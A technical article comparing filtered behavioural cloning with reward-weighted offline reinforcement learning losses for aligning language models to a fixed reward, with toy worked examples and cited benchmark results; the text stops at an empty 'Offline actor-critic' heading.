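# Behavioural cloning versus offline reinforcement learning losses for aligning language models to a fixed reward signal

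## Text generation as a decision problem with a fixed reward

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. Developers first train the model to predict large amounts of existing text, then adjust it so that its responses come closer to what people want. This second stage, usually called alignment or post-training, often uses scores assigned to responses. The scores may come from a reward model, which is a second network trained on human preferences, or from an automatic checker, such as a program that compares a final answer with the known solution.

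Suppose the model has already written many responses to each prompt and the scorer has graded them all. Behavioural cloning keeps the good responses and trains the model to imitate them, using the same next-token loss as in its original training. Offline reinforcement learning instead uses the scores in the loss, as weights, as targets, or to estimate how well a partial response is likely to score. "Offline" means that the model generates no new responses during this training.

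### One token at a time, or one response at a time

The standard formal model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process, in which an agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) describe text generation this way in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*. The state is the prompt $x$ plus the tokens written so far, $s_t = (x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$. The action is the next token, $y_t$, and the transition only appends that token to the state. The reward is zero at every step until the model emits its end-of-sequence token, when the scorer gives the finished response a single score, $R(x, y)$.

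Compared with a robot or a card game this is a peculiar environment, because all the chance in it comes from the model's own sampling. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, describe it as tree-shaped and deterministic: the prompt is the root, each token a branch, and each finished response a leaf that exactly one path reaches. The hard part is the reward. A score that arrives only at the end is a sparse reward, and working out which tokens earned it is the problem of credit assignment. General reinforcement learning often discounts later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ below 1, but Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, report that nearly all language-model training sets $\gamma = 1$. Every token in a response, early or late, then has the same return, namely the final score. (A smaller $\gamma$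 would shrink the reward of longer responses and so favour short ones.)

Since the state is just the prompt and the past actions, one can also treat the whole response as a single action. The problem then becomes a contextual bandit, in which the learner sees a context, chooses one of many actions, called "arms", and receives one reward before the episode ends. The difficulty is that the number of arms grows exponentially with the length of the response, as *REBEL* (2024) points out. Gulcehre and colleagues used a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a limit of 128 tokens per translation, which allows more than $10^{576}$ full-length responses to each source sentence. They sampled between 25 and 1,000.

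The bandit view treats each whole response as a single arm and ignores its internal structure. If two translations match for twenty words and the second then gets a number wrong, they are two different arms, and the formalism does not record that the error at word twenty-one made the second one bad. It also has no obvious place for a reward that arrives partway through a response. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes this last point and mentions a workaround that uses the attention weights in the reward model's final layer to spread the single score over individual tokens.

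The token view treats text generation like a control problem, in which an agent responds to a changing world, but the only thing that changes during generation is the text the model itself has written. In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method that samples a group of responses to each prompt and gives every token in a response the same credit, based on how far the response's score is above or below the group's average. They drop GRPO's penalty for drifting from a reference model, assume that each update stays within the method's clipping limits, and factor the shared credit out of the sum over tokens. The remaining objective raises the probability of correct responses and lowers that of incorrect ones, which they regard as a form of supervised fine-tuning. On benchmarks that included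 grade-school maths problems, a filtered imitation loop based on this interpretation performed about as well as GRPO.

I would take this as a result about GRPO more than about the decision process.

The reward does not have to be spread evenly over the tokens, and a method that estimated a separate value for each prefix would not collapse in the same way. Unlike ordinary cloning, the imitation loop that matched GRPO also trained on incorrect samples, giving them negative weight.

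### Policy, value, advantage and distance

The policy $\pi$ is the language model seen as a rule that gives each possible next token a probability. Multiplying along the response gives the probability of the whole:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The behaviour policy, $\mu$, is whatever produced the stored responses, and it need not be a single model. Gulcehre and colleagues kept the original human translations in the training set alongside the model's samples, so their behaviour policy was a mixture of the model and the human translators.

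The quantity that every method here tries to raise is the expected reward, the average score that a policy would earn if it answered prompts indefinitely:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[R(x, y)]$$

A toy case makes this concrete. There is one prompt, and the behaviour policy ever gives only four responses to it.

| Response | Behaviour probability | Reward | Contribution to the mean | Reward minus mean |
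|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.10 | −0.22 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.15 | +0.08 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.12 | +0.38 |
| D | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.05 | +0.58 |

The contributions add up to a mean reward of 0.42. The most probable of the four responses has the lowest reward, and the response with the highest reward has a probability of only 0.05.

The value of a state is the reward to be expected from that point on, if the policy finishes the response:

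$$V^\pi(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R(x, y) \mid s_t]$$

At the bare prompt, the value under the behaviour policy is therefore 0.42. The Q-value asks the same question after fixing one candidate for the next token, and the advantage is the difference between the two:

$$Q^\pi(s_t, a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R(x, y) \mid s_t,\, y_t = a], \qquad A^\pi(s_t, a) = Q^\pi(s_t, a) - V^\pi(s_t)$$

A positive advantage means the token does better than the policy's average choice at that point. If the action is a whole response, the last column of the table gives the advantage.

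The same example can also be analysed token by token. Suppose that A and B both start with "The", and that C and D both start with "In". The behaviour policy starts with "The" 80% of the time, and the mean reward after that start is 0.25 / 0.8, or about 0.31. After "In" it is 0.17 / 0.2 = 0.85. The advantage of the first token is therefore about −0.11 for "The" and +0.43 for "In". A learner that knew these values could act on the first token directly, but in practice it has to estimate them from scored samples, and only one in five of those starts with "In".

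The last definition measures how far one distribution has moved from another. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The KL divergence of $p$ from $q$ is the average, over responses drawn from $p$, of the logarithm of how many times likelier $p$ makes each response than $q$ does. It is zero only when the distributions agree, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. A policy that always answered D would be $\log(1/0.05) \approx 3.0$ nats from the behaviour policy and earn a reward of 1.0, while one that always answered A would be 0.69 nats away and earn 0.2.

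The order of the arguments to the KL divergence matters. The divergence is infinite when the behaviour policy comes first and the always-D policy second, because the behaviour policy produces A, B and C and the always-D policy never does. Zeng and colleagues show that cloning amounts to minimising the divergence with the data first, which pushes the model to cover everything in the data. The usual objective for reinforcement learning from human feedback puts the trained policy first, maximising expected reward minus $\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference model, usually the one from which training started, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises moving away from it.

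### Where the responses come from

The simplest approach is imitation, in which the model learns to reproduce supplied responses without using a reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that this assumes an expert wrote the data. Reinforcement learning from stored data can do without that assumption, since the reward scores show which parts of a mediocre dataset are worth copying.

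In fully offline learning, the model learns from a fixed set of scored responses and adds nothing to it. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, distinguishes this from the older, broader notion of off-policy learning, which covers any method that can use another policy's data, including methods that keep collecting more. The standard difficulty is that the dataset has no outcomes for actions nobody took. Trying those actions may be expensive or dangerous in robotics or healthcare, which *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) gives as motivating cases. By contrast, a language model can generate a new response and a fixed scorer can score it, so working offline is mostly a way to save computation.

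A middle course is to alternate between sampling and training. In each round, the current model generates a new batch of responses, the scorer grades them, and the model is trained on the stored batch, perhaps several times. The older literature calls this growing-batch reinforcement learning. Gulcehre and colleagues use this framework and call the two steps "Grow" and "Improve". Training within a round is still an offline problem with the usual limits, but the behaviour policy is updated to the trained policy at the start of each new round.

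Online learning shortens the cycle of sampling and training until the policy that generates the responses is nearly the same as the policy being trained. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the best-known example, samples from the current policy, estimates advantages with a learned value function, and clips each update to limit how far the policy moves in one step. According to Yang and colleagues, reinforcement learning on language models is now overwhelmingly online, with methods using fresh responses for a few gradient steps and then discarding them. Even these responses may not come entirely from the current policy. *Olmo 3* (2025) replaces the sampling model's weights without waiting for unfinished responses, which raises throughput by up to four times but means that a response can begin under one version of the policy and end under the next.

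*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats the last three regimes as different values of one parameter, the number of training steps between updates of the sampling model. The loss was always Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses and widens the gap in probability between the better and the worse. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 47.4% on the Math500 test before this training and 53.7% after training only on samples from the initial model. Updating the sampler every 100 steps raised the score to 58.9%, and fully online training did no better than that. On AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following judged by another model, the offline run won 53.2% of comparisons and a run with updates every ten steps won 81.6%. These results cover one loss and one small model, but the gaps are large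 enough that comparing one loss trained offline with another trained online gives almost no evidence about the losses themselves.

Terminology in this area can confuse how the data is collected with which loss is used. "Batch" reinforcement learning sometimes refers to training on a fixed dataset and sometimes to training on a growing one. *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* (2026) classifies imitation of filtered samples as offline reinforcement learning because the dataset is fixed, and the 2024 overview does the same for cloning in general. These usages are defensible, but they describe the data. Cloning and the alternatives to it differ in their loss, and either kind of loss can be used on a single fixed dataset or over several rounds of sampling.

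### Keeping the reward constant

A fixed reward is a scoring function that does not change during training. It can be a learned reward model, and its scores can be wrong. This definition excludes retraining the reward model on new human judgements between rounds, a remedy that Gulcehre and colleagues suggest for future work. It also excludes training the policy and the reward model together, as in the method Yang and colleagues describe.

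Fixing the reward makes it possible to compare losses experimentally. If the scorer changes while the policy trains, a higher average score may come from better responses or from a scorer that gives the same responses higher scores, and two losses that end with different scorers can't be compared on the same scale. Gulcehre and colleagues precomputed and stored the scores of each batch, and they treated the reward model's failures on unfamiliar text as a separate problem. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) controls the data for a similar reason, comparing GRPO with imitation of the model's own successful responses so that a mismatch in data or prompts cannot explain a gap between them.

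If only the responses in the toy case that score above 0.7 are kept, C (0.8) and D (1.0) remain. The cloning loss then treats them equally, whereas a loss that uses the reward can still prefer D. This suggests that cloning should do worse when the reward is fixed. But when Gulcehre and colleagues tried several reward-based losses in the same procedure, plain cloning of the filtered samples earned the highest scores from the reward model, even though the other losses were designed to raise those scores.

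## Cloning the samples that pass a reward filter

Filtered cloning is the simplest way to turn scored samples into a better policy. It trains the model to imitate only the responses whose reward passes a threshold. Developers use the reward only to select these responses. They can then repeat the process with the improved model, raising the threshold as they go.

### The Grow and Improve loops

Gulcehre and colleagues' Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) starts from a translation model already trained on human translations. In the Grow step, this model samples many translations of each source sentence at a temperature of 0.8. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely, and 0.8 often gave a broad range of rewards. The samples join the human translations, and the reward model scores the whole collection.

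The Improve step applies a filter $F(x, y; \tau)$, which equals 1 if the reward exceeds the threshold $\tau$ and 0 otherwise, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}_g}\big[F(x, y; \tau)\, \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}_g$ is the enlarged dataset. The human translations have to pass the same filter. Gulcehre and colleagues keep them in the mixture so that the policy does not drift away and collapse onto its own output.

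Sampling takes a lot of compute, so each Grow step supplies data for several Improve steps. Rewards are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the thresholds come from the sequence 0.0, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95, 0.99. A threshold of 0.0 means no filter, and runs with fewer Improve steps skip the lowest thresholds. Each Improve step continues training the model from the previous one, with a lower learning rate because a higher threshold leaves less data and language models overfit small datasets quickly. Training at each threshold ran for 500,000 gradient steps, and the checkpoint (saved copy of the model) with the best reward score was used for the next step. The useful number of Improve steps was five on the German–English dataset, four on Chinese–English and two on English–Chinese web text. Only the model from the last Improve step generates data for the next Grow step.

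A single threshold for all prompts can leave a hard sentence with no training examples. Gulcehre and colleagues therefore also tried a percentile filter, which keeps a fixed top share of each sentence's candidates. The reward rose with the percentile, levelled off beyond the 90th, and ended up close to the reward from the single threshold. They also tried setting each sentence's threshold at a chosen point between the mean and maximum scores of its candidates, with similar results. However, both of these filters keep a sentence's best candidates even when all of them are bad.

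### The distribution that the filter aims at

With unlimited samples and a model flexible enough to fit them, the cloning loss has an exact solution. Leaving aside the human translations, it is

$$\pi^{\tau}(y \mid x) = \frac{\mu(y \mid x)\,\mathbb{1}[R(x, y) > \tau]}{P_\mu\big(R > \tau \mid x\big)}$$

This is the behaviour policy $\mu$ restricted to samples that pass the threshold, with their probabilities scaled up to sum to one. Filtering does not change the relative odds of these samples. In the running example, C is three times as likely as D both before and after.

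| Threshold | Responses kept | Share of samples | New probabilities | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | A, B, C, D | 100% | 0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.42 |
| 0.4 | B, C, D | 50% | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.64 |
| 0.7 | C, D | 20% | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.85 |
| 0.9 | D | 5% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Filtering with a threshold at or above the mean reward raises the mean, because every response that passes scores higher than the old average. Gulcehre and colleagues build this condition into the algorithm, and they checked that the mean reward on each dataset was no higher than 0.7, their lowest filtering threshold.

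The condition is stricter than necessary if the model fits the kept responses perfectly. The overall mean reward is a weighted average of the means of the kept and discarded responses, and the kept responses always have the higher mean. Removing any low-scoring responses therefore raises the mean, as the 0.4 row shows. Under the stricter condition, every kept response scores above the old average, so the trained model still improves on that average even if it gets the proportions among the kept responses wrong.

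None of this guarantees that a real network improves, since a network trained on finitely many samples also assigns probability to responses that were not among them. A global threshold also changes the mixture of prompts. If 80 of 100 candidates pass for an easy sentence and 2 of 100 pass for a hard one, the easy sentence contributes forty times as many examples to the loss. An ideal model would still fit both targets, but a small one will use most of its capacity on the easy sentence.

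The exact solution also explains why the loop has to sample again. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes cloning the positive examples as minimising a cross-entropy loss whose target is the sampler's distribution reweighted by reward. The objective is bounded above, so the model can learn this target quickly and stably. But the target stays tied to the sampler, which limits how far the policy can improve before it needs fresh data. In the toy case, training at a threshold of 0.7 can never raise D's probability above one quarter. Sampling again from the trained policy produces D one time in four instead of one in twenty, so a threshold of 0.9 then keeps five times as many samples.

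### Other versions of the loop

The approach predates ReST. Expert iteration, a method from game-playing research, uses a planning search to find better moves and trains the policy to imitate them. STaR (Zelikman and colleagues, 2022) replaced the search with sampling. The model writes out its reasoning, and only reasoning that ends in the correct answer goes into the next training set. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (Yuan and colleagues, 2023) applied one round of this to school maths, drawing many solutions to each problem and keeping the correct ones. RAFT, from the same year, works with continuous rewards. It keeps a fixed top fraction of each new batch and takes a single Improve step before sampling again. ReST-EM (Singh and colleagues, 2024) returned to a binary check of correctness, dropped the human-written solutions, and restarted each round's training from the base model.

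Restarting from the base checkpoint each round is still common. *CUA-Master* (2026), which trains agents to operate a computer, does this to avoid drift. In each round, it trains the base checkpoint to imitate the verified trajectories (complete records of successful attempts) from all rounds so far. After these rounds, it switches to online reinforcement learning to get past a plateau.

Methods that clone reward-filtered samples have no penalty in the loss for moving away from the starting model, so only the small number of training rounds limits how far the model moves. *Agent Q* (2024) reports that these methods tend to perform worse than standard reinforcement learning in text generation, particularly on reasoning.

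### Cloning as a lower bound on expected reward

Filtered cloning resembles imitation with a quality check, and it can also be derived from the reinforcement learning objective. Qin and Springenberg (2025) derive it for the binary case in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, building on reward-weighted regression, an older method from robotics.

Let $r(x, y)$ be 1 if a response passes the filter and 0 if it fails. The policy's expected reward is then its pass rate. The stored responses came from $\mu$, so the expectation has to be rewritten in terms of $\mu$, with a correction called the importance ratio:

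$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}[u\, r], \qquad u = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}$$

This step assumes that $\mu$ gives some probability to every response that $\pi$ might produce. The next step uses the inequality $u \ge 1 + \log u$, which holds for all positive $u$ and is an equality only at $u = 1$. Since $r$ is never negative,

$$J(\pi) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[r\,(1 + \log u)\big] \;=\; p\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}^+}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big] + C$$

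Here $\mathcal{D}^+$ is the set of passing responses, $p$ is the share of samples that pass, and $C$ contains the terms that do not depend on $\pi$. Training can change only the average log-probability of the passing responses, which is the negative of the cloning loss. Lowering the cloning loss therefore raises a lower bound on the expected reward.

The lower bound equals the true pass rate only before training. In the toy case with a threshold of 0.7, the untrained policy has $u = 1$ everywhere, and both quantities are 0.2. Perfect training raises C from 0.15 to 0.75 and D from 0.05 to 0.25, so $u = 5$ for both. The true objective weights each passing response by 5, but the bound weights it by only $1 + \log 5 \approx 2.61$. As a result, the pass rate is 1.0 while the bound is 0.52. With a threshold of 0.9, $u$ reaches 20, the bound's weight is about 4.0, and the bound is only 0.20.

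A loose bound can still lead to a good policy. In the toy case, the policy that maximises the bound also has a perfect pass rate. The looseness matters when the model cannot fit all the kept examples at once. The gradient of the true objective weights each passing response by $u$, so it gives the most weight to responses whose probability under the current policy is highest relative to $\mu$. Cloning leaves out this factor and weights them all equally.

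Qin and Springenberg illustrate the drawback of cloning filtered samples with a choice between two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 1 half the time, the right lever always does, and the behaviour policy pulls them equally often. Filtering for success removes the failed left pulls, which show that the left lever is worse. Two-thirds of the remaining data are right pulls and one-third are left pulls. Cloning reproduces those proportions and gets an average reward of 5/6, although always pulling right would get 1.

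However, the example only works if chance affects whether a response passes. If the scorer always gives the same response the same grade, no response passes half the time, and the filter removes every failing response completely. The two levers therefore describe noisy scorers and unpredictable tasks better than they describe a fixed checker grading single answers.

### Importance weights

The bound is loose because the inequality is exact only where the policy equals $\mu$. Qin and Springenberg move that point by introducing an auxiliary distribution $q$ and applying the inequality to $\pi / q$ instead:

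$$J(\pi) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\frac{q(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\; r\,\left(1 + \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The two sides are now equal when $\pi = q$. The training loss still clones the passing responses, but multiplies each response's log-probability by $q/\mu$. The method uses a slightly outdated copy of the policy for $q$, so this ratio changes as the policy does. It is called importance-weighted supervised fine-tuning, or iw-SFT ("supervised fine-tuning" is the usual name for cloning in language-model work).

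With the two levers, the policy favours the right one by 2 to 1 after the first pass. If each later pass fits its reweighted data exactly, the odds rise to 4 to 1 and then 8 to 1, and the expected reward rises from 0.83 to 0.90 and then 0.94. The method achieves this with one stored dataset, while filtered cloning would need several rounds of sampling.

Weighting responses this way increases variance. The weight of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probability ratios, so if each of 1,000 tokens became just 1% likelier, the weight would be about 21,000. A few responses could then dominate the training. Qin and Springenberg clip and smooth the ratios to prevent this, which leaves the bound valid but looser.

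They tested the method on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with a curated set of 1,000 reasoning traces. In an earlier paper by a different team, plain cloning on this data had scored 56.7% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and 60.6% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. With importance weights, the scores were 66.7% and 64.1%, while the score on a third test, Math500, hardly changed. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the ten-point gain is three more correct answers.

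The experiment also differs from the derivation in two ways. A Gemini model wrote the traces, and its probabilities were not available, so the experiment used the starting checkpoint in place of $\mu$. The weights therefore measure how far the policy has moved since training began, which is not the ratio in the formula. Each question also did not have several passing responses, so the weights could only shift emphasis from one question to another.

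### Weighting tokens by their own probability

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, propose a simpler weight that needs no reference model. Their Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) multiplies the loss on each token by the probability that the model currently gives it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DFT}} = -\sum_t \mathrm{sg}\big[\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big]\, \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

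The stop-gradient operator $\mathrm{sg}$ holds the weight constant when the update is computed. The resulting gradient is the same as for maximising each token's probability, whereas cloning maximises its logarithm.

The motivation for DFT comes from rewriting cloning as if the policy had sampled the responses itself. The training signal then contains a factor $1/\pi$, which becomes very large when the model considers the correct response unlikely. Wu and colleagues blame this factor for unstable updates and poor generalisation. The argument is weaker than it seems, because cloning never samples from the policy, and the size of its gradient with respect to the correct token's logit (the raw score that the network turns into a probability) is $1 - \pi$, which cannot exceed 1. Under DFT the size of this gradient is $\pi(1 - \pi)$.

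| Current probability of the token | Pull under cloning | Pull under DFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

So DFT updates the model very little on tokens the model gives a very low probability, and mainly on those with intermediate probability. This should help when the model already has most of the skill being trained, and hurt when the training data contain something new to it.

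The results fit this reading. Wu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen maths model on 100,000 worked solutions and averaged its accuracy over five maths benchmarks. It scored 15.92% before this training, 18.01% after cloning, and 31.58% after DFT. On factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset, cloning improved accuracy from 31.24% to 36.62%, whereas DFT lowered it to 30.14%. Wu and colleagues conclude that DFT reinforces the model's existing predictions.

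Most of this evidence concerns solutions that somebody else wrote, but one experiment uses filtered cloning in the strict sense. The same Qwen model answered 100,000 questions four times each, and a checker kept about 140,000 correct responses. Cloning these responses gave an average of 23.97%, compared with 31.86% for iw-SFT and 35.43% for DFT. This is the most direct evidence that a different weight can improve on plain filtered cloning, though it comes from one small model on one kind of task.

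DFT's derivation also does little to explain its success, because the derivation is about whole responses and only the token-by-token version works. When Wu and colleagues weighted the loss by the probability of the full response, accuracy was 15.75%, slightly below the untrained model's, because these probabilities are so small that hardly any training signal remains.

With the worked solutions, DFT did better than iw-SFT on four of five models, by 1.3 to 4.2 points, while iw-SFT did better by 2.45 points on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model. The smallest gap is weak evidence, since Wu and colleagues report both 31.58% and 30.67% for what appears to be the same DFT set-up.

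### Anchoring the policy to its starting point

DFT creates a feedback loop in which likely responses get more weight, and training on them raises both their probability and their weight. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, show that DFT corresponds to a particular choice of $q$ in the bound above, and argue that this choice lets the policy drift while training concentrates on a shrinking part of the data. To counter this, they add the penalty $\lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{base}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$ to the DFT loss, with $\lambda = 0.05$. Because the base model is the first argument, the penalty is large when the trained model gives very low probability to responses that are likely under the base model.

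They trained on 10,000 examples in each field, using Llama-2-7B for medicine and code and Qwen2.5-7B for maths. The figures are average accuracies in per cent.

| Method | Medicine | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.4 | 12.6 | 20.3 |
| Cloning | 33.4 | 16.7 | 26.4 |
| Cloning with the KL penalty | 31.0 | 16.8 | not tested |
| DFT | 29.2 | 27.8 | 19.8 |
| DFT with the KL penalty | 42.0 | 28.8 | 27.0 |

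The penalty does not improve ordinary cloning, so the gain in medicine comes from combining it with DFT. In maths, DFT alone was half a point ahead with 30,000 examples, but the anchored version led by 30.5% to 26.0% with 100,000.

DFT did poorly on code here, but Wu and colleagues found that it improved Qwen models, including two built for programming. Llama-2-7B is weak at programming, so the difference again depends on how much prior knowledge the base model has. More data can also compensate for limited prior knowledge. With 100,000 medical examples, DFT overtook cloning, scoring 38.1% to cloning's 35.7%.

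These results weaken the idea that a tighter bound means a better model. Zhu and colleagues prove that DFT's bound is tighter than cloning's whenever the model's probabilities differ across the training examples. Yet with 10,000 examples, DFT scored below both cloning and the untrained model in two of the three fields. They attribute this to drift during training. But they also use final accuracy as a proxy for how tight a bound is, so their ranking of methods by accuracy is not independent evidence for the theory.

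Keeping a frozen copy of the base model for the anchor more than doubled memory use, from 39 to 88 gigabytes, but raised training time by only 24%. A version that trains only a small set of added weights needed 41 gigabytes and kept most of the medical gain, at 39.5%. In the same comparison, iw-SFT took 8.3 hours, while cloning took about half an hour, and iw-SFT did no better on the medical tests. Zhu and colleagues also mention proximal supervised fine-tuning, a related 2025 proposal that builds on PPO's way of keeping each update close to the previous policy.

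### More than one threshold

These repairs all weight the examples by the model's own probabilities but keep the reward binary, so they still don't use the difference between C's reward of 0.8 and D's of 1.0. Qin and Springenberg also tried a graded version that filters the data at several thresholds and pools the results, so a response that passes two thresholds appears twice. In the toy case, thresholds of 0.7 and 0.9 raise D's share of the target from 25% to 40% and the mean reward from 0.85 to 0.88.

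They tested this on simulated robots, each time starting from the best 10% of the stored attempts. On a two-legged walker with data of mixed quality, plain filtered cloning scored 58.8, the graded version 66.2, and the graded version with importance weights 75.8. The best of the dedicated offline reinforcement learning methods scored 81.8. On data from expert policies, the three cloning variants scored nearly the same.

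## Using the reward as a weight or as an input

Counting a response once for every threshold it passes is a crude way to give better responses more weight. A loss can instead weight each response by a function of its reward. The most common function comes from the KL-penalised objective used in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

### From a KL penalty to a weighted likelihood

Take the behaviour policy $\mu$ as the reference model. For one prompt, the objective is

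$$J_\beta(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, R(x, y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \mu)$$

Now define a new distribution by multiplying each behaviour probability by an exponential of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\mu(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \mu(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Solving this for the reward gives $R = \beta \log(\pi^*/\mu) + \beta \log Z(x)$. Substituting that into the objective leaves

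$$J_\beta(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. The constant $\beta$ is called the temperature. If one response scores $\beta$ higher than another, its odds against the other rise by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7).

The network still has to learn this distribution. Samples from $\mu$ can stand in for samples from $\pi^*$ if each one carries the right weight, and minimising $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$ then gives

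$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[\frac{e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}\, \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

This is the cloning loss with a weight on each response. A reward filter is the special case where each weight is 0 or 1.

The last step reverses the divergence, putting the target first as cloning does. A sufficiently flexible model reaches the same solution in either direction. A model too small to match $\pi^*$ will spread its probability over everything with substantial weight, whereas the original objective would have let it concentrate on the best part.

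### How much data the weights leave

In the running example, a temperature of 0.2 gives A, B, C and D weights of about 2.7, 12, 55 and 148. Multiplying these by the behaviour probabilities and rescaling gives target probabilities of 0.07, 0.18, 0.40 and 0.36, with a mean reward of 0.78.

Uneven weights waste data, because a few heavy samples dominate the loss. The effective sample size measures the waste. It is the number of equally weighted samples that would give an average about as reliable as the weighted one, and as a share of the samples drawn it is

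$$\frac{n_{\text{eff}}}{n} = \frac{\left(\mathbb{E}_\mu[w]\right)^2}{\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2]}$$

For a filter this is just the share of samples that pass.

| Weighting | Target for A, B, C, D | Mean reward | Distance from $\mu$ (nats) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1.0 | 0.39, 0.31, 0.21, 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.04 | 93% |
| Temperature 0.2 | 0.07, 0.18, 0.40, 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 27% |
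| Temperature 0.15 | 0.02, 0.10, 0.39, 0.49 | 0.85 | 1.29 | 17% |
| Temperature 0.05 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.05, 0.95 | 0.99 | 2.73 | 6% |
| Filter at 0.7 | 0, 0, 0.75, 0.25 | 0.85 | 1.61 | 20% |

At a temperature of 0.2, the exponential weights keep 27% of the data, compared with 20% for the filter, but they target a lower mean reward. Lowering the temperature to 0.15 raises that mean to 0.85, the same as the filter's. The weights then stay closer to the behaviour policy than the filter does, as the derivation guarantees, but they leave slightly less usable data. In this example, at least, the theoretically optimal weights have no clear practical advantage over a well-placed threshold.

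*AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), a study of offline learning from human games of the strategy game StarCraft II, shows that discarding data can weaken an agent. An agent that cloned 2.8 million recorded episodes from players with a skill rating above 3,500 won 84% of its games against a strong built-in opponent. An agent that cloned only the 32,447 winning episodes of players rated above 6,000 won 51%. An agent trained on the full set and then fine-tuned on about 22,000 winning episodes from top players won 89%. ReST follows a similar order by raising its reward threshold as training proceeds.

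### Advantage-weighted regression

The factor $Z(x)$ matters when there is more than one prompt. Suppose every candidate translation of an easy sentence scores 0.9, while the candidates for a hard sentence average 0.2 and the best scores 0.4. At a temperature of 0.2, without dividing by $Z(x)$, each easy candidate has a weight of 90 and the best hard one has a weight of 7.4. Most of the training would go into sentences whose candidates all score the same.

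Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, subtract a value estimate before taking the exponential, so the weight becomes

$$w_t = \exp\left(\frac{R - V^\mu(s_t)}{\beta}\right)$$

The easy candidates now have a weight of 1 and the best hard one a weight of 2.7. The method runs two regressions on stored data. The first fits a value function to the observed returns, and the second clones the actions with these weights. Peng and colleagues found the subtracted baseline crucial in simulated control tasks. They kept the temperature fixed, and they capped the weights because an occasional huge one made the gradients explode.

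Their loss still omits the normalising factor. The remaining part of that factor is at least 1 and grows with the spread of the scores, so prompts whose candidates have very uneven scores get too much weight.

Because the value depends on the text so far, different tokens of one response get different weights. In the toy case, the value is 0.42 at the bare prompt and 0.85 after "In". Response C scores 0.8, so its first token has a weight of about 6.7, but the token where it diverges from D has a weight of only 0.78. The target stays the same despite this apparently finer credit assignment, because at any given prefix the baseline multiplies the weights of all continuations by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are normalised. A model that fits its data exactly therefore gives the same probabilities as before, 0.07, 0.18, 0.40 and 0.36.

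The baseline therefore only affects which prefixes get the most weight when the model cannot fit everything, so an error in it does limited harm. At a temperature of 0.2, overestimating a prefix's value by 0.1 cuts that prefix's influence by 39% without changing which continuation is favoured. This holds only when the weight is computed from the observed final reward. Peng and colleagues preferred returns that partly rely on the value function, which performed somewhat better in their experiments. With those returns, errors in the value function can change the ranking of actions.

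### Offline actor-critic

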